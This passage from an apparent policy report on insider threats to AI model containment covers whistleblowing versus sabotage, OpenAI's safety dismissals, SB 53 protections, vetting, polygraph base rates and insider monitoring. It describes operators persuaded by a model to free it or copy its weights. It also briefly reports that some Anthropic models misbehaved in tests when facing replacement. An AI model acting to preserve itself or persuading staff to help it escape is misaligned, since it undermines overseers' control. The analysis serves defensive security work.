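This matters for containment because a control scheme confines, watches, tests and alters a model without its consent. Long, Sebo and Toni Sims discussed this conflict between safety and welfare in 2025 and called for research into measures that serve both. None of these authors suggests that an employee should let a model out. She would be risking the model's welfare, since whoever ended up running the copy might treat it worse.

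Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from trial and error, gives the best-known argument that AI will succeed humanity. He reasons that no authority can make humanity act as one, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level, and in time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He thinks people should prepare for this rather than resist it. Even if his prediction is right, it takes a further premise to show that the result would be good. His argument also gives an operator little reason to help an AI, since on his view the succession would come without her help.

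Sutton doesn't call for sabotage either, but his conclusion should worry defenders more than the other three beliefs do. Someone who thinks a model is a moral patient may still want humans to stay in charge, whereas someone who welcomes succession may not mind if the model she helps is misaligned. Executives can hold this view as well as engineers. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Google co-founder Larry Page argued in conversation for letting digital minds be free and expected the outcome to be good. Tegmark describes an opinion, not anything Page did with Google's systems.

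Advocates of open weights say that publication lets outsiders inspect a model and stops a few companies from gaining too much power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also argued in 2024 that foreign states are good at espionage and most technology companies are poor at preventing it, so keeping models closed mainly denies them to everyone else. He was talking about Meta's decision to publish its own models, which any owner may do. Some activists go further and endorse taking material without permission. In 2008 Aaron Swartz urged people with access to academic journals to copy the papers and share them, even where the law forbade it. Whoever leaked Meta's first LLaMA model in early 2023 may have felt the same way about AI. Meta began giving the model's weights to approved researchers in late February, and a copy was on a public message board about a week later. Nobody has publicly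 established who put it there or why.

Of the convictions that might lead someone to help an AI, the most common inside AI companies is that the employer is the danger. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked for anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, which amounts to a conditional defence of breaking company rules.

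Other insiders resign and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and was due to testify to the New York City Council the next month at its speaker's request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported on an Anthropic resignation that same month. The departing researcher said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed. People who fear the models have less reason than most to free one. If one of them turned to sabotage, she would more likely delete weights or wreck a training run. The exception would be an operator who thought that her executives meant to misuse a model and that the model was right to resist them.

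### How common these views are

Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about AI with subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that AI. The median researcher put the chance that such systems would exist at 1 per cent by 2024, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. In both groups, more people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but far fewer supported this than supported protecting animals or the environment.

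In surveys reported in 2023, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that one in five US adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, and that 38 per cent favoured legal rights for sentient AI. But 69 per cent wanted to ban sentient AI, so people who care about AI's interests don't necessarily want more of it, or want it free of human control. The institute ran these surveys before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out, and didn't ask whether anyone would break a rule on a model's behalf.

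Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided that LaMDA was a person, is still the clearest documented case of a laboratory employee whose stated views raised this concern. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish, who co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, to study the welfare of its models, and in 2025 he put the chance that Claude or another current system was conscious at about 15 per cent. There is no sign that he has broken any rule. If a company treated such an estimate as a warning sign, it would have to investigate researchers for doing the work it hired them to do.

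Worry about the industry is too common to be a warning sign. Three former OpenAI researchers counted 394 of the company's employees among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 petition for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

### Telling a whistleblower from a saboteur

Since so many loyal employees hold these beliefs, a company has to judge what people do. Four tests help.

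- What does she disclose? A record of ignored alarms is evidence of danger. Weights, passwords or a description of a gap in the monitoring are a means of causing it. An administrator who quietly widens a model's permissions discloses nothing, so she isn't a whistleblower whatever her motive.
- Who receives it? A regulator, a prosecutor or a board can act on a warning and keep the details private. A competitor has no such duty, and a post on the internet reaches everybody.
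- Did she try lawful channels first? She may have a good excuse if the only channel leads to the person she is accusing, or if the harm is hours away.
- Can anyone undo the harm if she turns out to be wrong? A false report costs an investigation. Nobody can recall published weights.

The last test matters most. An operator whom a model has gradually persuaded will feel as justified as one who has found real wrongdoing, and she can't tell which she is by examining her conscience. If she goes to the Attorney General, someone else checks her reasoning before anything irreversible happens.

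The tests can give conflicting results. A safety researcher who shows a journalist an internal risk assessment fails the second test and can't take the disclosure back, but she may have tried every other channel and revealed nothing that helps an attacker. Reasonable people will disagree about her case, but they shouldn't need to argue about an engineer who copies out a model because it asked to leave.

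### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator, in its investigation of the break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

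OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it didn't link to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (EconoTimes) relays a Wall Street Journal report that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on the encrypted messaging app Signal.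 OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says elsewhere that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to monitors. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed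 it, that they didn't, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press report about a new kind of model that is harder to monitor.

On the first test, nobody has publicly accused the three of passing on weights or touching a model's controls, but OpenAI hasn't said what information they mishandled. The known recipients were an evaluator that OpenAI had invited in, people at other AI companies and an outside researcher, and the dispute is over whether the three had permission to share what they did with those recipients. On the third test, Balesni and Wang both say they kept their superiors informed. As for undoing harm, a conversation can't be taken back, and disappearing messages make it hard to check what was said. That counts somewhat against whoever switched them on, although many people use the feature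 for ordinary privacy.

From the public record, the case looks like a dispute about how staff may work with outsiders, and only OpenAI holds the evidence that could settle it. The record doesn't show sabotage, and it doesn't quite show whistleblowing, since the researchers say they were doing their jobs, not reporting wrongdoing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

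### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law protecting people who report dangers at AI companies. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify.

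The law defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as harmful theft of model weights or a deadly loss of control. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

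| Report | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken law, including SB 53, reported to a government agency or a manager | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A catastrophic risk that breaks no law, reported to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Either of these, made public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Not protected |

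The first row covers more than it appears to. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about them, so an employee who sees her company ignoring its framework can report a violation of the law. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

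The gaps matter for the people closest to the models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments removed contractors, board members and most job roles from the bill. Outside evaluators have no protection, and the fine for retaliating is $10,000, against up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. Lawyers also disagree about what a dismissed employee could win. The Institute for Law & AI expects her to be entitled to damages, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* complains that the statute doesn't provide for them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that the law leaves it to individual employees to report a specific danger before it does harm, because the company has no duty to do so. (They can get free legal advice from charities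 such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative.)

Korbak, Wang and Balesni were probably covered employees. But METR isn't a government authority or a manager, so SB 53 wouldn't have protected what Korbak told it, however alarming.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of serious dangers that break no law, and stop companies from using contracts to waive those rights. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

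### When security silences a warning

Someone preparing to report wrongdoing often behaves like someone preparing to steal information. She may be unhappy at work, read files outside her usual duties, keep copies and talk privately to outsiders. A programme designed to detect those signs will also flag her.

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration began monitoring the computers of a group of its own scientists, whom it suspected of leaking a manufacturer's confidential information. The New York Times reported two years later that the software had also captured their messages to members of Congress and to their lawyers. In 2014 Senator Chuck Grassley described a meeting at which the head of the FBI's insider threat programme told the senator's staff that whistleblowers were safe, because they would have to register and the programme would then know to avoid them. But an employee who is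 still deciding whether to speak has nothing to register, and surveillance is most likely to deter her at that stage.

OpenAI's history shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell the two apart. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said, in an account covered in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, that he had received a formal warning for telling board members that OpenAI's defences against foreign theft were badly inadequate. He said the alleged leak was a planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is right, the company disciplined him for reporting the kind of weakness that an insider-threat programme is meant to fix.

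Other companies face similar accusations. A former xAI engineer says in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised safety concerns about its chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Some of these dismissals may have been fair, but colleagues who can't see the evidence will draw their own conclusions. Wang's case could be especially damaging because security teams depend on people reporting their own mistakes. If staff believe that she reported her accidental access within minutes and lost her job anyway, the next person to open the wrong email may keep quiet.

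Good internal channels for warnings should reduce leaks, because an employee who gets an answer inside the company has less reason to go to a journalist. The evidence is indirect, since it covers lawsuits rather than leaks. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at American public companies and found that firms whose staff used these channels more faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. But good management may explain both the heavier use of the channels and the fewer lawsuits.

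A reporting channel can be trusted only if the people who hunt for leaks can't see who uses it. A company could also have a board committee review the evidence before dismissing anyone who works on safety. Korbak and colleagues ask for a simpler measure, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A list of approved evaluators, messaging apps and types of document would protect honest researchers and make a real leak easier to spot. OpenAI will need such a list soon because it has promised independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which would make them insiders too.

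None of this would satisfy an operator who wants AI to replace humanity. It should work best on people who think their employer is the danger, and they are also the largest group.

### Promises to retired models

A company can try to remove the grievance of people who think a model is a moral patient. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was fairly neutral about its own retirement but asked for a standard process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic adopted versions of both. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying customers.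 It later gave the model a newsletter because the model had asked for somewhere to publish its thoughts.

Anthropic's reasons for promising not to delete models included the models' possible welfare and the users who would miss them, but also safety, because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The promise may also reduce the risk from human sympathisers, since an engineer who thinks deleting a model would be like killing it has less reason to smuggle out a copy if the company will keep the original. But Anthropic must guard a growing archive of weights indefinitely, and an insider could steal any set in it.

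In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called this line of work "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He argued that treating models as possible moral patients would feed people's delusions and lead to campaigns for AI rights. By the same reasoning, an engineer who watches her employer interview a model about its wishes might conclude that those wishes matter.

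He may be right about the direction of the effect, but Anthropic's promise can't be the main source of the belief. Lemoine reached his conclusion in 2022 at a company that told him he was wrong, and a fifth of American adults already thought some AI was sentient two years before the promise. Nobody has measured whether such gestures make a company's own staff more or less willing to break rules for a model. The interviews seem riskier than the archive, because they leave a written record of a model's stated preferences, which a sympathiser can read as a list of requests that the company refused. Anthropic could reduce that risk by publishing its reasons whenever it refuses a request, so that staff who disagree can challenge the decision openly.

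## Can vetting keep untrustworthy people out?

Vetting means checking a person's trustworthiness before hiring and during employment. It is fairly good at finding debts, convictions and false qualifications. It is much worse at finding the rare employee who will betray an employer, because tests for rare traits mostly flag innocent people, and because most insider threats have nothing to hide when they join.

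### How governments vet people

An American who needs a security clearance first fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, finances, drug use, arrests and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records and talk to the applicant and people who know them. An official then reviews the results and decides whether to grant the clearance. In spring 2026 the investigation alone took 82 days for high-risk posts, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. The council estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80 per cent of people start work sooner, on a preliminary decision made after only some of the checks.

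Some agencies add a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. A detective can ask a suspect about a particular missing file, but an examiner screening staff has no specific event to ask about. The questions are therefore general, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. Honest people may not be sure of the answer.

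The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out stricter, mandatory procedures for people who work with nuclear weapons. A certifying official, usually a commander, reviews the candidate's clearance, personnel file and medical record, then interviews them. Afterwards, supervisors, colleagues and medical staff must report anything that might make the person unreliable. Grounds for removal include drug or alcohol misuse, negligence, crime, a poor attitude, and illness that impairs judgement. No test exists that proves reliability, so officials presume people are reliable until they find evidence to the contrary.

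The best-known removal figures date from the mid-1970s, when the Defense Department told Congress that it was removing about 5,000 people a year from a programme of nearly 120,000, or roughly 4 per cent. Drug abuse was the leading reason. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) notes that people can ask for reinstatement once the reason for their removal no longer exists. This should make people less inclined to hide a problem.

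### Why screening for rare traits fails

A removal rate of 4 per cent is possible because drinking, drug use and carelessness are fairly common. Spying is far rarer, and that changes what a positive test result means. Let p be the base rate, here the share of staff who are insider threats. Let d be the detection rate, the share of threats that a test flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of loyal staff that it flags. Flagged threats then make up p × d of the workforce, and flagged loyal staff make up (1 − p) × f. So the share of flagged people who are real threats is

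p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, nearly everyone tested is loyal, and even a low false-alarm rate produces more innocent suspects than guilty ones.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. An examiner can set a strict threshold, which fails people with even moderately suspicious responses, or a lenient one, which fails only those with the most suspicious responses.

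| Result | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 16% | 0.39% |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the strict threshold, the formula gives 0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16), so about 1 in 200 people who fail is a spy. With the lenient one, it gives 0.001 × 0.2 / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0039), or about 1 in 20, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. No threshold avoids both problems. At an 80 per cent detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 16 per cent to 0.08 per cent for half of the people who fail to be spies.

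Passing the lenient test only slightly lowers the estimated chance that someone is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found that many officials thought a pass cleared a person of suspicion.

Doctors screen for uncommon diseases by following a cheap test with a more accurate one, but the council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Repeating the strict test wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the errors in the two rounds were unrelated, about 256 loyal employees and 6 spies would fail both times. In practice, an honest person who is nervous the first time will probably be nervous the second time too.

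The true base rate is probably lower than 1 in 1,000. More than 20 million Americans have held clearances since the Second World War, and about 150 of them, or fewer than 1 in 100,000, appear as spies in Herbig's data. Even if ten times as many were never caught, a person who failed the strict test would have only about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being a spy.

Real polygraphs are also less accurate than the one in the example. The council drew on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, and concluded that polygraphs do much better than chance when the questions concern a specific incident, but are almost certainly less accurate in screening. People can learn to beat them. Ana Montes passed one in 1994, after her Cuban handlers had taught her how.

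Agencies seem to have chosen lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported significant responses or admissions in 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence tests, about 3 per cent. Strict screening at the CIA once left several hundred cases unresolved at the same time, and the agency effectively suspended the officers concerned, some for years. In 2006 the Energy Department, whose laboratories the council had studied, stopped using polygraphs to screen staff unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

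### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames passed two CIA polygraphs while spying for Moscow. He had also passed one when he joined the agency in 1962, after admitting that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a delivery bicycle. Police and credit records showed nothing against him, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). In February 1983 a routine background check found no serious problem with alcohol, although he had been so drunk after a car accident in Mexico City that he couldn't recognise the American official sent to help him.

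He began selling secrets in April 1985. In a polygraph on 2 May 1986, he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. Ames explained that he worked on Soviet operations, was about to move to Rome, and worried that the Soviets might approach him there. The examiner believed him, asked the questions again and passed him. The FBI looked at the charts in 1993 and concluded that nobody had ever resolved his reaction to that question, and that he had also reacted to questions about disclosing secrets. (By then he was a suspect, which may have influenced how they read the charts.)

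By 1989 Ames had paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000, and a colleague had reported his sudden wealth. A background investigation raised further questions about his spending. The CIA Inspector General found that the examiners who gave him a polygraph test in 1991 never received this information. He passed again, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. His financial records would probably have helped the examiners more than a better polygraph.

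Ames was not yet a spy when he was checked in 1962. Herbig and Wiskoff found that few American spies intended to spy when they applied for access, so even a perfect entry check would have let most of them in. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) give the example of Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful Afghan official killed in 2011 by a guard who had worked with his family for seven years. They add that no check can stop a loyal employee from acting to protect a kidnapped relative.

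Entry checks are still worth having, because a better one could have stopped Montes and Walter Kendall Myers, who were already helping Cuba when they took the jobs that gave them access to secrets.

### What vetting does catch

The formula shows that vetting works better when the trait is common and leaves a record. Suppose, using invented figures, that one applicant in ten hides a criminal conviction, and a records search finds 80 per cent of them while wrongly matching 1 per cent of everyone else. About 90 per cent of the hits would be correct. An employer can also check a hit against court papers, but has no comparable way to check a suspicious heartbeat.

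Vetting may also deter people. Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year, but he is not a reliable witness, and he went on spying after he passed. The National Research Council thought it likely that polygraphs deter some people and prompt others to confess, but it found surprisingly little research on deterrence. These effects depend on people believing that the test works. Fear of being wrongly flagged may also keep good applicants away.

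Continuous vetting is meant to catch people who become untrustworthy after they join. American agencies used to repeat their investigations every five or ten years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018, computers search official records for signs of trouble and alert security staff. By the end of 2022 the government had enrolled everyone in national security posts, and in June 2026 it stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. FedManager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program* describes a case in which an alert arrived the day after a court issued a warrant for attempted murder.

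The Defense Department says it now learns of possible problems three years sooner on average for people with Top Secret clearance and seven years sooner for those with Secret clearance, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2022) reports 45,000 valid alerts about 31,000 people, and says 40 per cent of the alerts contained information new to officials. It also says the alerts don't pick up foreign relatives or overseas connections.

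These figures measure how quickly the government hears about an arrest or a debt. There seems to be no public estimate of how many betrayals this prevents. Records would have revealed little about Montes, and would reveal as little about an operator whom a model had persuaded.

Alerts also create work, and the number awaiting a full investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the spring of 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors' employees from moving to new posts. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because of delays in improving the system. Congress's audit office found that more than 60 per cent of the data it reviewed on the clearance process was unreliable (GAO, 2025).

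Martin and Mercer's broader criticism is that many established practices in personnel security have little empirical evidence behind them. The research on polygraphs is poor, but there is enough of it to show how they fail, whereas nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for a hiring manager's impression that a candidate is trustworthy.

### Vetting at AI companies

Screening for disloyalty works no better in a small workforce. Suppose an AI company gave the strict polygraph from the example to 200 operators, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an insider threat. The company would expect about 32 to fail, although there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 200 is a threat. Software that caught 95 per cent of threats and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of loyal operators would still flag about 10 loyal people, whom the company would struggle to replace.

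A 1988 federal law bars most private American employers from screening staff or applicants with polygraphs. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) notes that Congress exempted government agencies. Given the evidence, polygraph screening would be of little use to companies anyway.

Discrimination law limits how American employers can vet people. They can't reject applicants because of their national origin, and they generally can't prefer citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law or government contract requires it. Excluding foreigners would also rule out many of the best researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that among leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A company can lawfully ask everyone the same questions about second jobs, outside companies and payments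 from foreign governments. Linwei Ding might have lied if asked, but a false answer would have given Google a reason to dismiss him before it found the theft.

Screening for beliefs is even worse. The Sentience Institute's surveys suggest that if a company treated belief in AI sentience as a warning sign, its false-alarm rate would be about 20 per cent, higher than the strict polygraph's. The company might also break the law. Federal law protects religious belief, and Blake Lemoine described his view of LaMDA as religious. California also forbids employers from controlling employees' political activities.

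Fast hiring weakens even ordinary checks. The nuclear programme relies on colleagues who know a person well enough to notice a change, but in a company that doubles in a year, half the staff have been there less than a year. OpenAI has grown several times over since November 2023. Remote hiring adds the risk of a false identity. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff in security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews. His background check was clean because he had stolen a real American's identity. KnowBe4 caught him when his laptop began loading malicious software.

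Contractors may get less scrutiny than employees. Martin and Mercer point out that the people who fine-tune models are often poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. An AI company that leaves vetting to its suppliers may not know what they checked, though it could require specific checks in the contract and audit them.

The most useful measures are therefore fairly routine. A company can check identity in person, confirm past jobs with the employers themselves, and give newcomers little access until the checks are complete. It should also vet people again when they become operators. Otherwise, someone hired to write a mobile app may have access to model weights three years later based only on the original check.

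### Government clearances for AI staff

Some people want the government to do the vetting. In 2024, the year OpenAI dismissed him, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that staff at the leading AI companies would need strict vetting and security clearances. A few staff already have clearances because their companies' models run on classified networks.

The government has access to information that a private employer doesn't, including intelligence reports on whom foreign spies have been meeting. Lying on the security clearance questionnaire is a federal crime. The government also vets clearance holders continuously and can brief them on classified details of the threats they face. These advantages help against a foreign state trying to recruit someone who has access to model weights.

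Security clearances are much less useful against an operator who wants to help a model than against a spy. Investigators ask about loyalty to the United States, money, drugs and foreign ties. A patriotic engineer with no debts could pass on every count while believing that the model is a person her employer is holding captive. Clearances have a mixed record even against ordinary espionage, since Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes both held them while spying.

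Nationality is the biggest practical obstacle. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold a security clearance, so a company that required one for every job would lose many of its best researchers, perhaps some to foreign competitors.

Clearances would also give the government power over who may work at a private company. An operator who lost her clearance would lose her job, and courts have rarely reviewed the reasons for revoking a clearance since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. It employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI company that publicly criticised the government could lose its operators in the same way, and an employee thinking of reporting a danger to Congress would have another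 reason to keep quiet.

The case for clearances is strongest for the few people who can copy the weights of the most capable models, because foreign intelligence services have most to gain from recruiting them. For other operators, the rules for American nuclear power stations are a better model. Federal regulations require the private companies that run the stations to check the identity, work history, credit and criminal record of anyone who will have unescorted access to sensitive areas. The companies must also arrange a psychological assessment, train staff to report worrying changes in behaviour, and repeat some of the checks every few years. Workers don't have to be citizens, and they can ask for a review if the company refuses them access. Before AI companies could copy this system, Congress would probably have to let them use the FBI's criminal records, and it could guarantee workers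 the right to a review in the same law.

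## Can monitoring catch an insider in time?

Few people who turn out to be insider threats have anything to hide when they join, so an employer usually has to notice a later change in their behavior. Monitoring, which means recording and reviewing staff activity to find misuse of access, eventually catches many of them. But the known cases often went on for months or years first, and in some of the worst, people had seen the warning signs and done nothing.

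### What computers record and what colleagues notice

Automated monitoring works from logs. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) lists what an employer can see on its network, including logins, access to sensitive files, web browsing, email and printing. Some actions, such as copying a file from a laptop to a memory stick, leave no trace on the network, so the employer also needs monitoring software on each machine. A central system gathers the logs and sends an alert when activity breaks a rule or departs from a person's usual pattern. It might flag someone who is logged in at a desk but whose badge wasn't scanned at the building's entrance. That check fails if a colleague scans the badge for them, as one did for Linwei Ding. An analyst then decides whether to close the alert or pass it on.

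Colleagues notice things that logs don't record, such as heavy drinking, a grudge or sudden wealth. They may tell a manager, the personnel department, a security officer or an anonymous hotline. They can also spot theft that involves no computer. Stephanie Jaros and colleagues at PERSEREC reported in 2019 that 73 per cent of the people they studied who took sensitive government material used no technology to get it out. The most common method was to hide it in a bag or clothing, and eleven people memorised it.

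Someone has to combine the two kinds of information. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for US federal agencies, has separate chapters on staff awareness, network monitoring and integrated analysis. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends a team drawn from several disciplines, with an analysis hub and legal advice, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. For example, the personnel department may know that an engineer has resigned while the security team knows that he downloaded a lot of data last night, and neither fact means much without the other.

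### What CERT's cases show

CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected insider incidents since 2001. By 2021 it had more than 3,000, and in nearly all of them a court had convicted the culprit or found them liable. The incidents include theft of intellectual property, sabotage, fraud, espionage, misuse of access, workplace violence and accidents. CERT has analysed a little over 1,600 of them in detail (Miller, 2021, *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry*). More than a quarter of the organisations harmed were victims of fraud in financial services, so the collection is a better guide to insider incidents at banks than at AI laboratories.

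The best evidence on detection comes from fraud. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) used US Secret Service files to examine 67 insider frauds, mostly at American financial firms. The victims took almost 32 months on average to discover them, and Miller's later figure is 42 months. In the 2012 study, managers' frauds lasted an average of 33 months and other employees' 18. Frauds by accountants lasted 41 months and those by customer service staff 10. The accountants were often the only people checking the accounts.

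Nearly half the fraud case files didn't record how the fraud was discovered. Among the rest, audits uncovered 41 per cent of the frauds, complaints from customers or suspicious colleagues 39 per cent, and fraud-detection software 6 per cent. The last figure probably understates what software can do, because a fraud that a program blocks on the first day rarely becomes a Secret Service case, as Cummings and colleagues acknowledge.

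Stolen money leaves a gap in the accounts, which gives auditors an advantage with fraud that they would lack with an AI operator. A closer comparison is the 49 CERT cases in which insiders used programming, for example to alter source code or plant a logic bomb (harmful code set to run later). Collins, Cappelli and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, found that other employees most often detected these insiders, and that a system failure exposed 20 per cent of them. Logs were useful mainly afterwards, for working out how much damage the insider had done.

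A company may need luck to catch an insider in time, as one of CERT's cases shows. A systems administrator at a firm that managed prescription benefits feared losing her job, so she planted a logic bomb that would have wiped more than 70 servers. She kept the job but left the bomb in place, and when it failed to go off on the planned day, she fixed the error. A colleague found the bomb by chance while investigating a fault, fourteen months after she created it.

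Information theft is hard to catch for a different reason. *The prince of insiders* (2024), a study of 86 court cases of intellectual property theft, notes that victims typically discover the theft only once the material has gone, which is too late for model weights.

Gardner and colleagues draw 22 practices from the collection. Several concern monitoring: identifying the most valuable assets and watching those first, learning what normal activity looks like for each role, watching administrators more closely than other staff, and combining records from different departments. Another is reviewing departing employees' recent activity, because the collection links far more incidents to a dismissal (375) or a resignation (245) than to any other source of stress. CERT's researchers found that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving, so the guide recommends that the review cover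 at least those 90 days.

These recommendations are sensible but not well tested. They are based on a collection of failures, which doesn't reveal how many unharmed companies did the same things. A fixed review window can also miss earlier copying. A review of the 90 days before Ding resigned would have missed the more than 1,000 files he had finished copying seven months earlier.

### Five false alarms a day

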